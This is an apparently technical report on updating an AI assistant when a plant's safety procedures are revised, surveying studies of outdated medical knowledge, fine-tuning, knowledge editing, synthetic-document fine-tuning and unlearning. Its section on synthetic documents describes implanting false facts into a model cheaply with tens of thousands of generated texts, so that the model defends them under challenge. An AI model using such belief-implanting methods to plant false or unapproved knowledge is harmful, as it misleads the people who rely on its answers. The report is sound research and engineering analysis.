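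### Medical tests of old and new knowledge

Nobody seems to have run a large test of this kind on plant procedures, so the best measurements come from medicine, where professional bodies publish dated revisions. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from Cochrane reviews, which collect and weigh the research on a medical question. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and labelled its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". In a sample of 100, two annotators judged 95 per cent of the questions and 92 per cent of the labels correct.

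A later review had reached a different conclusion on 512 of the questions, which make up MedChangeQA. The annotators checked all their labels by hand. In 2011, for instance, reviewers found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little.

Vladika and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, on the questions without giving them any documents. On MedChangeQA the models gave the outdated label 32 to 41 per cent of the time; choosing among the three labels at random would give it about 33 per cent of the time. Six models' answers matched the outdated labels better than the newest ones, mostly by small margins, while those of Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the newest better. These figures suggest that the models had learned neither conclusion well, and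 are weak evidence that they had specifically memorised the old one.

The pattern is clearer in the full set, where five of the models had lower average scores for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although most of the later reviews came out before the models' training data ended. Vladika and colleagues suspect that this is because older findings have had longer to spread. They searched OLMo 2's public training data and found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, though, because OLMo 2 was one of the two models that did better on the newest labels.

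The second study used real revisions of clinical guidelines, which are closer to P-12 because they tell staff what to do. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and built TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. They used language models to extract and check the changes and to write the questions. Each question describes a case, names the guideline and its year, and offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible alternatives that match neither, and "I don't know".

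The table gives results for five of the models, in per cent. The remaining answers were invalid.

| Model | Current option | Outdated option | Neither version | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 0.5 |

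GPT-5 made fewer mistakes than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, but 84 per cent of its wrong choices were the outdated recommendation, compared with 60 per cent for Qwen. Workers will find it harder to spot an instruction that was once correct than one that makes no sense, especially if they learned the job under the old rule.

A model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, was a poor guide to which guidelines it had learned. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A model may therefore still give the old version of a procedure that a site revised well before the cutoff. Guan and colleagues explain the decline much as Vladika and colleagues do, saying that newer guidance has had less time to appear in other texts.

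The two studies differ on which version models tend to give. In MedChangeQA, most models leaned slightly towards the old conclusion, while in TempoMed-Bench every model gave the current recommendation far more often than the outdated one. Better models are not the main reason for the difference, because GPT-4o was tested in both studies. It gave the outdated answer 39 per cent of the time in MedChangeQA and 8 per cent in TempoMed-Bench.

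The form of the questions probably explains much of the gap. TempoMed-Bench includes the year, spells out each recommendation and allows the model to decline to answer, which GPT-4o often did. MedChangeQA gives no date and requires a verdict on the evidence, where "not enough information" is easy to confuse with "refuted". A technician who asks "What gas tests does Tank 1 need?" gives no date or list of options, so I expect GPT-5's 71 per cent to overstate how well an assistant would do in ordinary use.

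### Asking what an old revision required

Guan and colleagues also tested whether models could recall the older guidelines. They changed only the year in each question, to that of the earlier version, so that the outdated option became the right answer. The models' accuracy on these historical questions was only 25 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on the current ones.

Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget historical knowledge, but a model that ignored the year and always chose what it took to be good practice would produce a similar pattern. Another of their tests gives some support to this second explanation. For guidelines with exactly two versions, they asked models whether they agreed with each version's recommendation for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right year in 3.6 per cent of cases, which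 the published percentages suggest was 2 out of 55. In 78 per cent, its answers changed irregularly from year to year.

This is a serious weakness for an accident investigator who asks what Revision 4 required on 27 February. The assistant may answer "readings at three depths", so the investigator should work from the archived document. A model that fails to recall Revision 4 when asked may still have it in its weights, and may give the hatch reading to a technician who never mentioned a revision.

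Search tools helped less than one might expect. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two biomedical systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, that let a model look things up before answering. This test used different baselines from the main test.

| Model and tools | Current versions (%) | Historical versions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
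| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the retrieved documents, and describe a case in which the model found the right cancer guideline but still answered wrongly. The search log they print for that case suggests a simpler explanation, because it shows the guideline's abstract, which does not include the follow-up schedule needed to answer the question. A plant assistant would have the same problem if it retrieved the title page of P-12 but not page nine.

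### Fine-tuning on the new revision

Suppose the site has trained a model on Revision 4 and wants to update it. Staff first turn Revision 5 into training examples, usually questions paired with correct answers. They need many wordings of each question, and should include cases in which a worker has to apply the rule as well as recite it. They may also mix in questions about other procedures to preserve the model's accuracy on them, or write synthetic documents that treat the new rule as established.

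For these examples, the software usually calculates the loss only on the answer:

−(1/|a|) × Σₖ log P(aₖ | q, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

Here q is the question and a is the answer. Training raises the probability of "readings at three depths" after questions like those in the examples. Because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, the old answer becomes less likely after those questions. But training does not directly change the probability of the old answer in other contexts, such as a work plan or a half-completed permit. Whether the change carries over depends on how the model has stored the rule.

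Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *FineTuneBench* with the commercial fine-tuning services OpenAI and Google offered at the time. They trained five models on small sets of questions and answers, then asked them the original questions and new ones that required the same knowledge. The updates included real changes to medical guidelines and made-up new names for functions in a software library. The table gives the best accuracy among the three OpenAI models, in per cent.

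| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical: original question | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Medical: patient case | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Software: original question | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Software: writing code with the new name | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Google's two Gemini 1.5 models could barely learn even the original questions. Across all five models, average accuracy on the new questions was 37 per cent for entirely new facts and 19 per cent for updates. Wu and colleagues suggest that updates are harder because the model has to replace existing knowledge everywhere it occurs.

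One of their examples is very close to the tank problem. Guidance on vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had raised the age for routine vaccination of healthy adults from 60 to 75. After training, GPT-4o gave the new threshold correctly. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. A model updated on P-12 could likewise answer "three depths" to an auditor and still write a single hatch reading into a work plan.

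The models also learned answers without learning when those answers applied. After GPT-4o was trained on the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024, it gave the same figure, 103 degrees, for 8 September 2025, which was still in the future. No model scored above 10 per cent on questions altered in this way. A site that trains a model on the temporary ventilation rule for Tank 3 should not expect the model to stop giving that rule after it expires on 30 June.

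These 2024 percentages are no guide to what fine-tuning can achieve now, because Wu and colleagues used models that newer ones have long since overtaken and left most of the services' settings at their defaults. It is still sensible to test separately whether a model can recite a rule and whether it can apply it.

### Damage to other answers

Changing the gas test can also change answers that should have stayed the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied this in four recent open models of 2 to 31 billion parameters, using a network of 432,562 facts. Two facts are neighbours in the network if they share an entity, such as a person or a city.

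For each update, the researchers replaced a true answer with a false but plausible one, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They trained the model on 150 question-and-answer pairs about the change, plus 400 about distant facts and 100 from other subjects to limit damage to its other knowledge. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added sets of numbers. Then they asked the model about facts up to five links from the changed one, using only questions it had answered correctly before the update.

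Overall, 36 per cent of those answers were now wrong, ranging from 21 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 52 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B. In one experiment with Qwen3.5 9B, answers about 94 per cent of the immediate neighbours changed from right to wrong, as did answers about 75 per cent of the facts five links away. Testing only the procedures that refer to P-12 would miss distant errors of this kind.

Popular facts were disrupted most. Zhang and colleagues define a fact's popularity by how many facts have the same answer. At a plant, "the shift supervisor" might be the answer to dozens of questions about who authorises a job. If Revision 5 makes a gas tester responsible for authorising tank entry, updating the model could disrupt its answers about hot work and electrical isolation, which the supervisor still has to authorise.

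To reduce the damage, Zhang and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

total loss = update loss + λ × Σ KL(original model's answers ‖ updated model's answers)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The sum runs over a small set of "anchor" questions whose answers should not change, and λ is the term's weight, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.1. Using popular facts as anchors reduced the average proportion of spoiled answers in Qwen3.5 9B from 79.8 to 68.0 per cent, while randomly chosen anchors reduced it to 74.7 per cent. A plant could not accept a model that still gives wrong answers on two thirds of the neighbouring facts it previously got right.

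Real revisions may do less harm than these figures suggest. Telling a model that Lyon is the capital of France contradicts much of what it has learned, whereas most models have learned little about one site's tanks. The scoring also required an exact match with an accepted name, so some changes in phrasing may have counted as errors. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test long series of updates, and a busy plant may revise several procedures every month.

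With low-rank adaptation, the site can discard the added numbers, return to the original model and train again on only the procedures now in force, instead of building one update on top of another. This removes what the assistant learned from Revision 4 in earlier fine-tuning, although the original model may have learned similar gas tests from public guides. The site must repeat the training for every revision and retest the assistant on all its procedures, including unchanged ones.

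## Editing a procedure inside a trained model

Fine-tuning on Revision 5 changes whichever weights help the model predict the new text. Knowledge editing aims to find where the network stores one fact and change only that fact. If this worked for procedures, a site could correct the gas test without retraining the assistant on its whole library.

### Rewriting one fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit replaces o with a new object, o*. "Locate-then-edit" methods first find the weights that supply the object, then calculate a change to them.

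*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential method of this kind, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. To find the parts that recall facts, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, and then with the noise but with one internal state restored to its normal value. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came through the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

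ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these feed-forward parts as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that enters the matrix and identifies the subject. The value v is the list that comes out and carries what the model recalls about it, so Wk ≈ v. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns the desired value for one key and disturbs the others as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

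- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v\* is the new value. The software adjusts it until the model gives the new object, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the subject is.
- C summarises the keys the layer already uses, estimated from Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the gap between the desired and current outputs, scaled to fit.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

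Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, a measure of how much the two keys overlap. If the model represents "P-12" and "P-13" in similar ways, an edit to P-12 will also affect P-13.

### Many edits, and protection for everything else

A revision rarely changes one fact, and repeating ROME for each of them works badly. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one update for a whole batch:

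Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R holds the gaps between their desired and current values. C₀ is a summary of the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets their weight relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. After 10,000 MEMIT edits in one batch, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

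MEMIT still trades old knowledge against new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and calculated a projection P such that ΔPK₀ = 0 for any change Δ. Adding ΔP to the weights leaves the outputs for those keys as they were, since (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. AlphaEdit then chooses the Δ that minimises

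‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where V₁ holds the new values and Kₚ the keys of facts edited earlier. The terms fit the new facts, keep the change small and protect previous edits, in that order.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent with MEMIT. But its score on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. The mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because the software treats very small numbers as zero. A sample of Wikipedia facts does not include a plant's isolation procedure, so the site would have to add it to the sample.

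### Four tests of an edit

Researchers judge edits by four tests, whose names vary slightly between papers. Applied to P-12, they look like this:

| Test | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The new answer to the question used for the edit | "What gas test does P-12 require?" |
| Generality | The new answer to a reworded question | "How do I check the air before going into Tank 1?" |
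| Locality | Unchanged answers to unrelated questions | "Who authorises electrical isolation?" |
| Portability | Use of the new fact in further reasoning | "Is a two-metre sampling hose long enough?" |

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) formally defines locality as the edited model giving the same answer as the original model. An assistant can therefore have perfect locality while giving a superseded isolation rule, if it gave the same rule before the edit.

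### Why P-12 is not a triple

An engineer could write the main change as (P-12, requires as its gas test, readings at three depths), but that leaves out most of what makes P-12 a procedure.

In the temporary ventilation rule for Tank 3, the subject is "P-12". ROME calculates its key at the last token of the subject's name, and these models process text from left to right, so words after "P-12" cannot affect the key. The edit therefore supplies the same value whether the question continues with "for Tank 1" or "for Tank 3 on 15 July". The tank and the date can still affect later layers, but the edit doesn't provide a separate answer for each case. Making "P-12 for Tank 3" the subject would help only with questions phrased that way.

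Effective dates cause a similar problem. MEMIT does not allow two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects, so a site can't store both the old gas test and the new one as what P-12 "requires". It would need a separate subject or relation for each revision, but technicians seldom mention revision numbers. The order of steps needs more triples, such as (ventilation, comes before, entry), and nothing links them into a sequence. The withdrawal of P-09 can't be written as a triple because it leaves no new object.

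Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had this difficulty when they used AlphaEdit on facts that took several paragraphs to describe. They split each description into single-sentence claims and had a language model rewrite each claim as a change of object. Short rewrites, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", left out the context that linked the claims, while longer ones added noise to the representation the edit relied on. Using many rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

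Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) come closest to a test on procedures with the benchmark in *ScEdit*. They edited single facts and then asked "how" questions whose answers depended on them. For example, a model that has learned of Singapore's visa exemption for Chinese tourists should stop including a visa application in its steps for a trip there from Beijing. GPT-4 wrote each set of steps using the old fact. The researchers cut the text off just before the detail that the edit had replaced and checked whether the edited model would continue with the new one.

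Scores fell by an average of 27 per cent compared with a similar test on reworded factual prompts. On Llama 3, MEMIT succeeded on 98.6 per cent of direct prompts but only 58.9 per cent of unfinished instructions. ROME did better, at 99.95 and 90.2 per cent. An assistant completing a half-written permit or work package faces much the same task as with the unfinished instructions. ROME's score on GPT-J dropped from 99.6 to 74.3 per cent when the edits were real changes taken from Wikipedia, which resemble revisions more than invented facts do. P-12 is probably a harder case, because its revision changes the steps as well as a fact mentioned in one of them.

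### How the early scores came out so high

Most published success rates came from a scoring method that technicians could not reproduce. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a set of 19,249 ordinary questions from three question-answering collections. They used editing to correct a model's wrong answers one at a time, starting from the original model each time. On Llama 2 7B, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier work. Rates ranged from 1.2 per cent for GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, to 58.5 per cent for ROME and 61.1 per cent for a form of fine-tuning.

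When Yang and colleagues scored edits on the same questions in the old way, the average across three models was 95.6 per cent, so the questions were not the main cause of the low scores.

One cause was teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer up to each token and asks only for the next one. Suppose the correct answer is "readings at three depths", but the edited model would answer "one reading at the hatch" on its own. Under teacher forcing, the tester marks "one" wrong, replaces it with "readings" and asks for the next word. Given "readings", the model may well produce "at", "three" and "depths". If each word counts as a token, the model scores 75 per cent, even though its own answer would have told the crew to take a single reading.

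Testers also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct answer. "Readings at three depths, or one at the hatch" would get full marks because the last five words would be cut. In a real example, the question was when April Fools' Day ends at noon. The edited model gave the expected "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues changed the scoring one part at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. WISE is a method that keeps edits in a separate part of the model. The figures below are percentages, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

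| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old method: bare question, teacher forcing, cut-off, credit for matching tokens | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Add ordinary task instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Let the model write its own answer | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Have another model judge whether the answer is right | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

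Removing the cut-off did the most damage to all three methods. This matters more for safety instructions than for trivia, because if an obsolete alternative follows the correct gas test, the crew has to choose between them.

Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 edits in succession. Average success fell to about 10 per cent, and ROME's to 0.1 per cent. The fine-tuning method still averaged 40.5 per cent, but the edited models lost most of their ability to answer unrelated questions. When the researchers applied MEMIT in batches of 20, each new batch damaged earlier edits. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, though no method tested in batches reached 30 per cent for 1,000 edits. As with low-rank adaptation, a site using MEMIT would therefore do better restarting from the original model for each update.

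### Teaching a change through synthetic documents

In the RSV example, a fine-tuned model recited the new vaccination age but did not apply it. Slocum and colleagues tested for this kind of gap by measuring what they call belief depth, meaning whether a model uses a new fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does other true statements. They compared three ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

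The synthetic-document method starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which a new fact is true, including background and consequences. A language model then writes about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and revises them for consistency. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated answers.

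One of the 24 implanted facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting only one aspect of a fact. Models given the facts in a prompt used them in their work but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Models trained on synthetic documents used and defended the facts, except for some that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

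All 24 facts were false, so the results do not transfer directly to real revisions. A true revision is probably easier to implant, because training worked better the more plausible a fact was to the original model, and a gas test at "three depths" is entirely plausible. A true revision also agrees with the permits, training slides and equipment records that the site updates along with it. Prompting may look weaker in these results than it would with real procedures, because it is reasonable for a model to drop a false claim when questioned.

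However, Revision 4 was once correct, and the site may have trained the same model on it. The experiment did not test whether a model can retain both an old rule and a new one and apply each on the right dates. Resistance to argument could also become a fault if Revision 6 restores a simpler test, because a model with Revision 5 deeply embedded may contradict a technician who has the current page.

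The generated documents would worry a document controller because the full set for one fact contains 40,000 unapproved texts about a safety procedure. Generating that set with an inexpensive model cost about $80. The effect usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which is still far too many to review by hand. Making the documents less varied made little difference to direct questions but weakened the model's use of the fact in other contexts, where outdated steps are likely to survive. Naming respected people and institutions in the documents did not help much. It mattered more that the documents stated the fact clearly and did not contradict one another.

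### Thousands of edits in a row

Much of the 2026 work addresses the collapse after repeated edits, starting with a study that cast doubt on AlphaEdit's guarantee. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the original results at 2,000 edits but found that performance broke down at around 5,000. On Llama 3 8B, the share of cases in which the model preferred the new object fell from 99.3 to 49.0 per cent, roughly chance. A site that turned each revision into 25 single-sentence edits would reach 5,000 edits after 200 revisions.

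AlphaEdit also failed on the Phi-3 and Gemma-2 models, perhaps because their layers differ from those it was designed for. Text from the edited models was often incoherent even when the probability scores looked excellent, although Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a fault in the published software. As edits accumulated, Llama 3 8B got worse at general reading questions and at distinguishing harmless requests from those it should refuse.

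Other methods keep working through many more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports runs of about 20,000 edits, made one at a time, with success rates averaging 11.5 percentage points above the strongest competing method. *HiEdit* (2026) covers 8,000 single edits and also measures whether earlier edits survive later ones. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) goes up to 500,000. Scores for MEMIT and AlphaEdit often fell to near zero, while three methods that use "lifelong normalization", which keeps updates on a steady scale as edits accumulate, remained stable in most set-ups. Two other methods that use it still performed poorly, so normalization alone was not enough.

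An edited model can be stable without giving usable answers. Jung, Son and Lim (2026) tested for both in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. Their method, GLIME, trains on the new fact together with a few earlier edits and some general examples of better and worse answers. It also blocks changes in directions that earlier edits used. The table shows percentage results for Llama 3.1 8B after a full run of successive edits.

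| Test | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited fact, teacher forcing | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| Edited fact, model writes its own answer | 60.4 | 83.0 |
| Reworded question, own answer | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| Unrelated question, own answer | 20.9 | 37.9 |
| Multiple-choice question using the fact | 43.4 | 63.3 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 7.9 | 18.4 |

GLIME largely closes the gap that teacher forcing had hidden and works much better with rewording, but it does little to improve reasoning. A model that can state the new gas test but fails four out of five questions that combine it with another fact can't safely help plan a tank entry.

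These methods also assume that each edit changes a different fact, as GLIME's definition requires, but a site revises the same procedure repeatedly. AlphaEdit's third term protects earlier edits, so if the edits for Revisions 5 and 6 produce the same key, that term holds the output at the old value while another pulls it towards the new one. With equal weights, the best compromise moves the output at most halfway to the new value. GLIME could likewise keep training the model on Revision 5 from its store of earlier edits. To avoid this, the site would have to remove an edit from the protected set as soon as a new revision superseded it.

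LightEdit, the method Jung, Lee and Lim propose, avoids this by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It keeps the edits in an external list, finds those relevant to a question and gives them to the model, while lowering the probability of the first token of the old answer. On one standard benchmark, it scored 95.4 per cent for reliability and 99.7 per cent for locality, compared with 91.4 and 37.9 per cent for AlphaEdit. Deleting an entry from the list reverses the edit. But if the old and new revisions both begin with "Take", lowering the probability of that word doesn't help the model choose the new one.

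### Consequences that should change too

Changing the gas test should also change the answers about which hose to carry and what to write on the permit, but not the answer about who may enter. Researchers call such further changes ripple effects, whether they are wanted or not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also spoiled 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

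Before each edit, Huang and colleagues' own method, JNO, lists the facts that should change and those that should stay the same, then calculates the new values together. Facts with similar keys get compatible values, and the method allows less change where a key is close to one it must preserve. On Llama 3, its three scores for wanted changes ranged from 58 to 73 per cent, and its two scores for preservation were 64 and 72 per cent. The best competing results were 5 to 14 points lower. Huang and colleagues generated the lists partly with logical rules. A plant could start its lists from the links in its configuration records.

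JNO also rejects an edit when the planned values do not produce the intended answers. In one test it rejected 3.7 per cent of requests. This is sensible, but it leaves the old instruction in the model, so the site would need to record each rejection and stop using the assistant for that procedure until somebody had resolved the problem.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict which other facts an edit would disturb. They compared the model's internal representations of two facts at a single layer before any edit. They expected an edit to one fact to disturb the other more when the representations were more alike, even if the facts were unrelated. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this similarity and the measured disturbance was roughly 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. On average, this was 62.2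 per cent higher than the correlation for an earlier technique that compared the facts' gradients, the weight changes that training on each would make.

Baser and colleagues calculated these similarities for 11,427 facts. A site could do the same for its question bank and, after editing P-12, retest the answers most at risk first, including those about procedures that never mention tanks. The correlations may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise a correlation. The method also predicts how far an answer's probability will shift, and even a small shift can make a right answer wrong if the model was nearly undecided.

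## Removing a withdrawn procedure by unlearning

Knowledge editing needs a new answer to replace the old one, and P-09 has none. Suppose P-09 told crews how to clear a blocked transfer line with compressed air, and the site now leaves that job to a specialist contractor. If a technician asks for the steps, the assistant should say that the site withdrew P-09 on 1 March, that no procedure replaces it, and that the maintenance supervisor can call the contractor.

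Unlearning provides none of that information. At best it removes the steps from the model, which can still be dangerous without them. Its pre-training included plenty of text about pipes, blockages and compressed air, so it can put together a plausible method. The technician then gets instructions that no engineer has reviewed, whereas the site had at least approved P-09 once.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of its cardiovascular risks. A model invented a description of the drug after one unlearning method and produced strings of repeated symbols after another. The repeated symbols are the safer failure because nobody would act on them.

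The invented description would pass the usual tests of unlearning. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers mainly treat unlearning as a privacy task and accept false answers, provided they resemble those of a model that never trained on the material. That makes sense for a home address, since a wrong address protects the person about as well as no address, but wrong steps for clearing a pressurised line do not protect anyone. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, proposes "honest ignorance" as the goal instead. Its method trains the model to drop the old answer and, separately, to decline the question.

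Gu and colleagues measured how often models declined questions about hazardous biology after unlearning, and whether the models declined again when asked a second time. They started from RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the unwanted material. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
| --- | --- | --- |
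| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| After RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then training to reply "I don't know" | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |

ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, moves the model's internal representation of the forgotten material towards the pattern that appears when the model declines a question. Starting from a different unlearning method, it reached 63.0 per cent for both questions. The second question matters at a plant because a technician who hears that P-09 is unavailable may well ask roughly what the procedure was.

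### Forgetting by further training

Most unlearning is approximate: the software trains the existing model a little more, in a direction that makes the unwanted answers less likely. The site would prepare a forget set, such as questions about P-09 with the old steps as answers, and a retain set of material the model should keep. The retain set could include the other procedures and the withdrawal notice. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, write the combined loss in a standard form:

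total loss = average of log P(a | q) over the forget set + λ × average of −log P(a | q) over the retain set

Here q is a question, a is its answer and λ sets the weight of the retain set. The retain term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The forget term is the same loss with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes P-09's steps less probable. Training on the forget term alone is called gradient ascent because it increases the ordinary loss on the forget set. Researchers usually call the method gradient difference when they add the retain term.

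The weakness of gradient ascent is that log P has no lower limit. After the probability of an old step has fallen from one in two to one in a million, the software can still reduce the loss by lowering it to one in a billion, so it keeps changing weights that the model needs for other things.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a forget term that levels off:

(2/β) × log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

P is the probability the model now gives to the old answer, P₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β controls how sharply the term levels off. With β = 1, the push against an answer is proportional to 2r/(1 + r), where r is P/P₀. This factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the answer is ten times less likely than it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. Answers the model has already stopped giving therefore have little further effect on the weights.

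### Retraining and removable modules

Exact unlearning is a stricter standard. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as producing a model that follows the same statistical distribution as one trained from scratch without the forget set. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same files rarely give identical weights.

The obvious way to meet this standard is to retrain the model without the withdrawn procedure. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes another, in which developers divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models. To remove a document, they retrain only the model whose data contained it. Both approaches need much more computing and storage than approximate unlearning, but many researchers regard exact unlearning as the gold standard.

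If the tank site itself added the knowledge by low-rank adaptation, retraining may take fairly little compute. The assistant will learn the same steps again unless the new training files leave out both P-09 and the slides and old permits that quote it.

A site could go further and keep each group of documents in its own add-on module. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) does something similar for personal data. It keeps each user's data in a separate directory, and the shared model and its subject modules hold no information about individual users. To remove a user, the operator deletes the directory and then checks that the answers match those of a model without that user's data. If the site trained a module on P-09 alone, it could delete the module on 1 March. But the paper covers users' preferences, and procedures refer to one another much more than users do. If P-12 repeats two steps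 from P-09, those steps would remain in P-12's module after P-09's was deleted.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead inserts small adapters into selected layers to suppress unwanted knowledge and leaves all the original weights unchanged. This limits damage to the model and is easy to reverse. But the knowledge is still in the original weights, so P-09 comes back if an engineer moves the assistant to a new server and forgets to copy the adapters.

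### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model that no longer recites P-09 may have lost the steps, or it may have learned not to give them in reply to certain questions. Paul and colleagues tested this with claims from scientific papers, including 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote several kinds of question about each claim, such as multiple choice and true or false, and divided the questions into two sets. They made a model forget the answers to one set, then tested it on the other. If the model had lost the claim itself, it should have failed both sets.

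Unlearning mostly did not extend to questions that were not used in training. On the retracted papers, gradient difference reduced the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B from 88 to 45 per cent on the training questions, but only from 85 to 78 per cent on the others. NPO with a retain term had a much wider effect on Llama 3 8B, reducing accuracy on the other questions from 76 to 13 per cent, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65 to 51 per cent.

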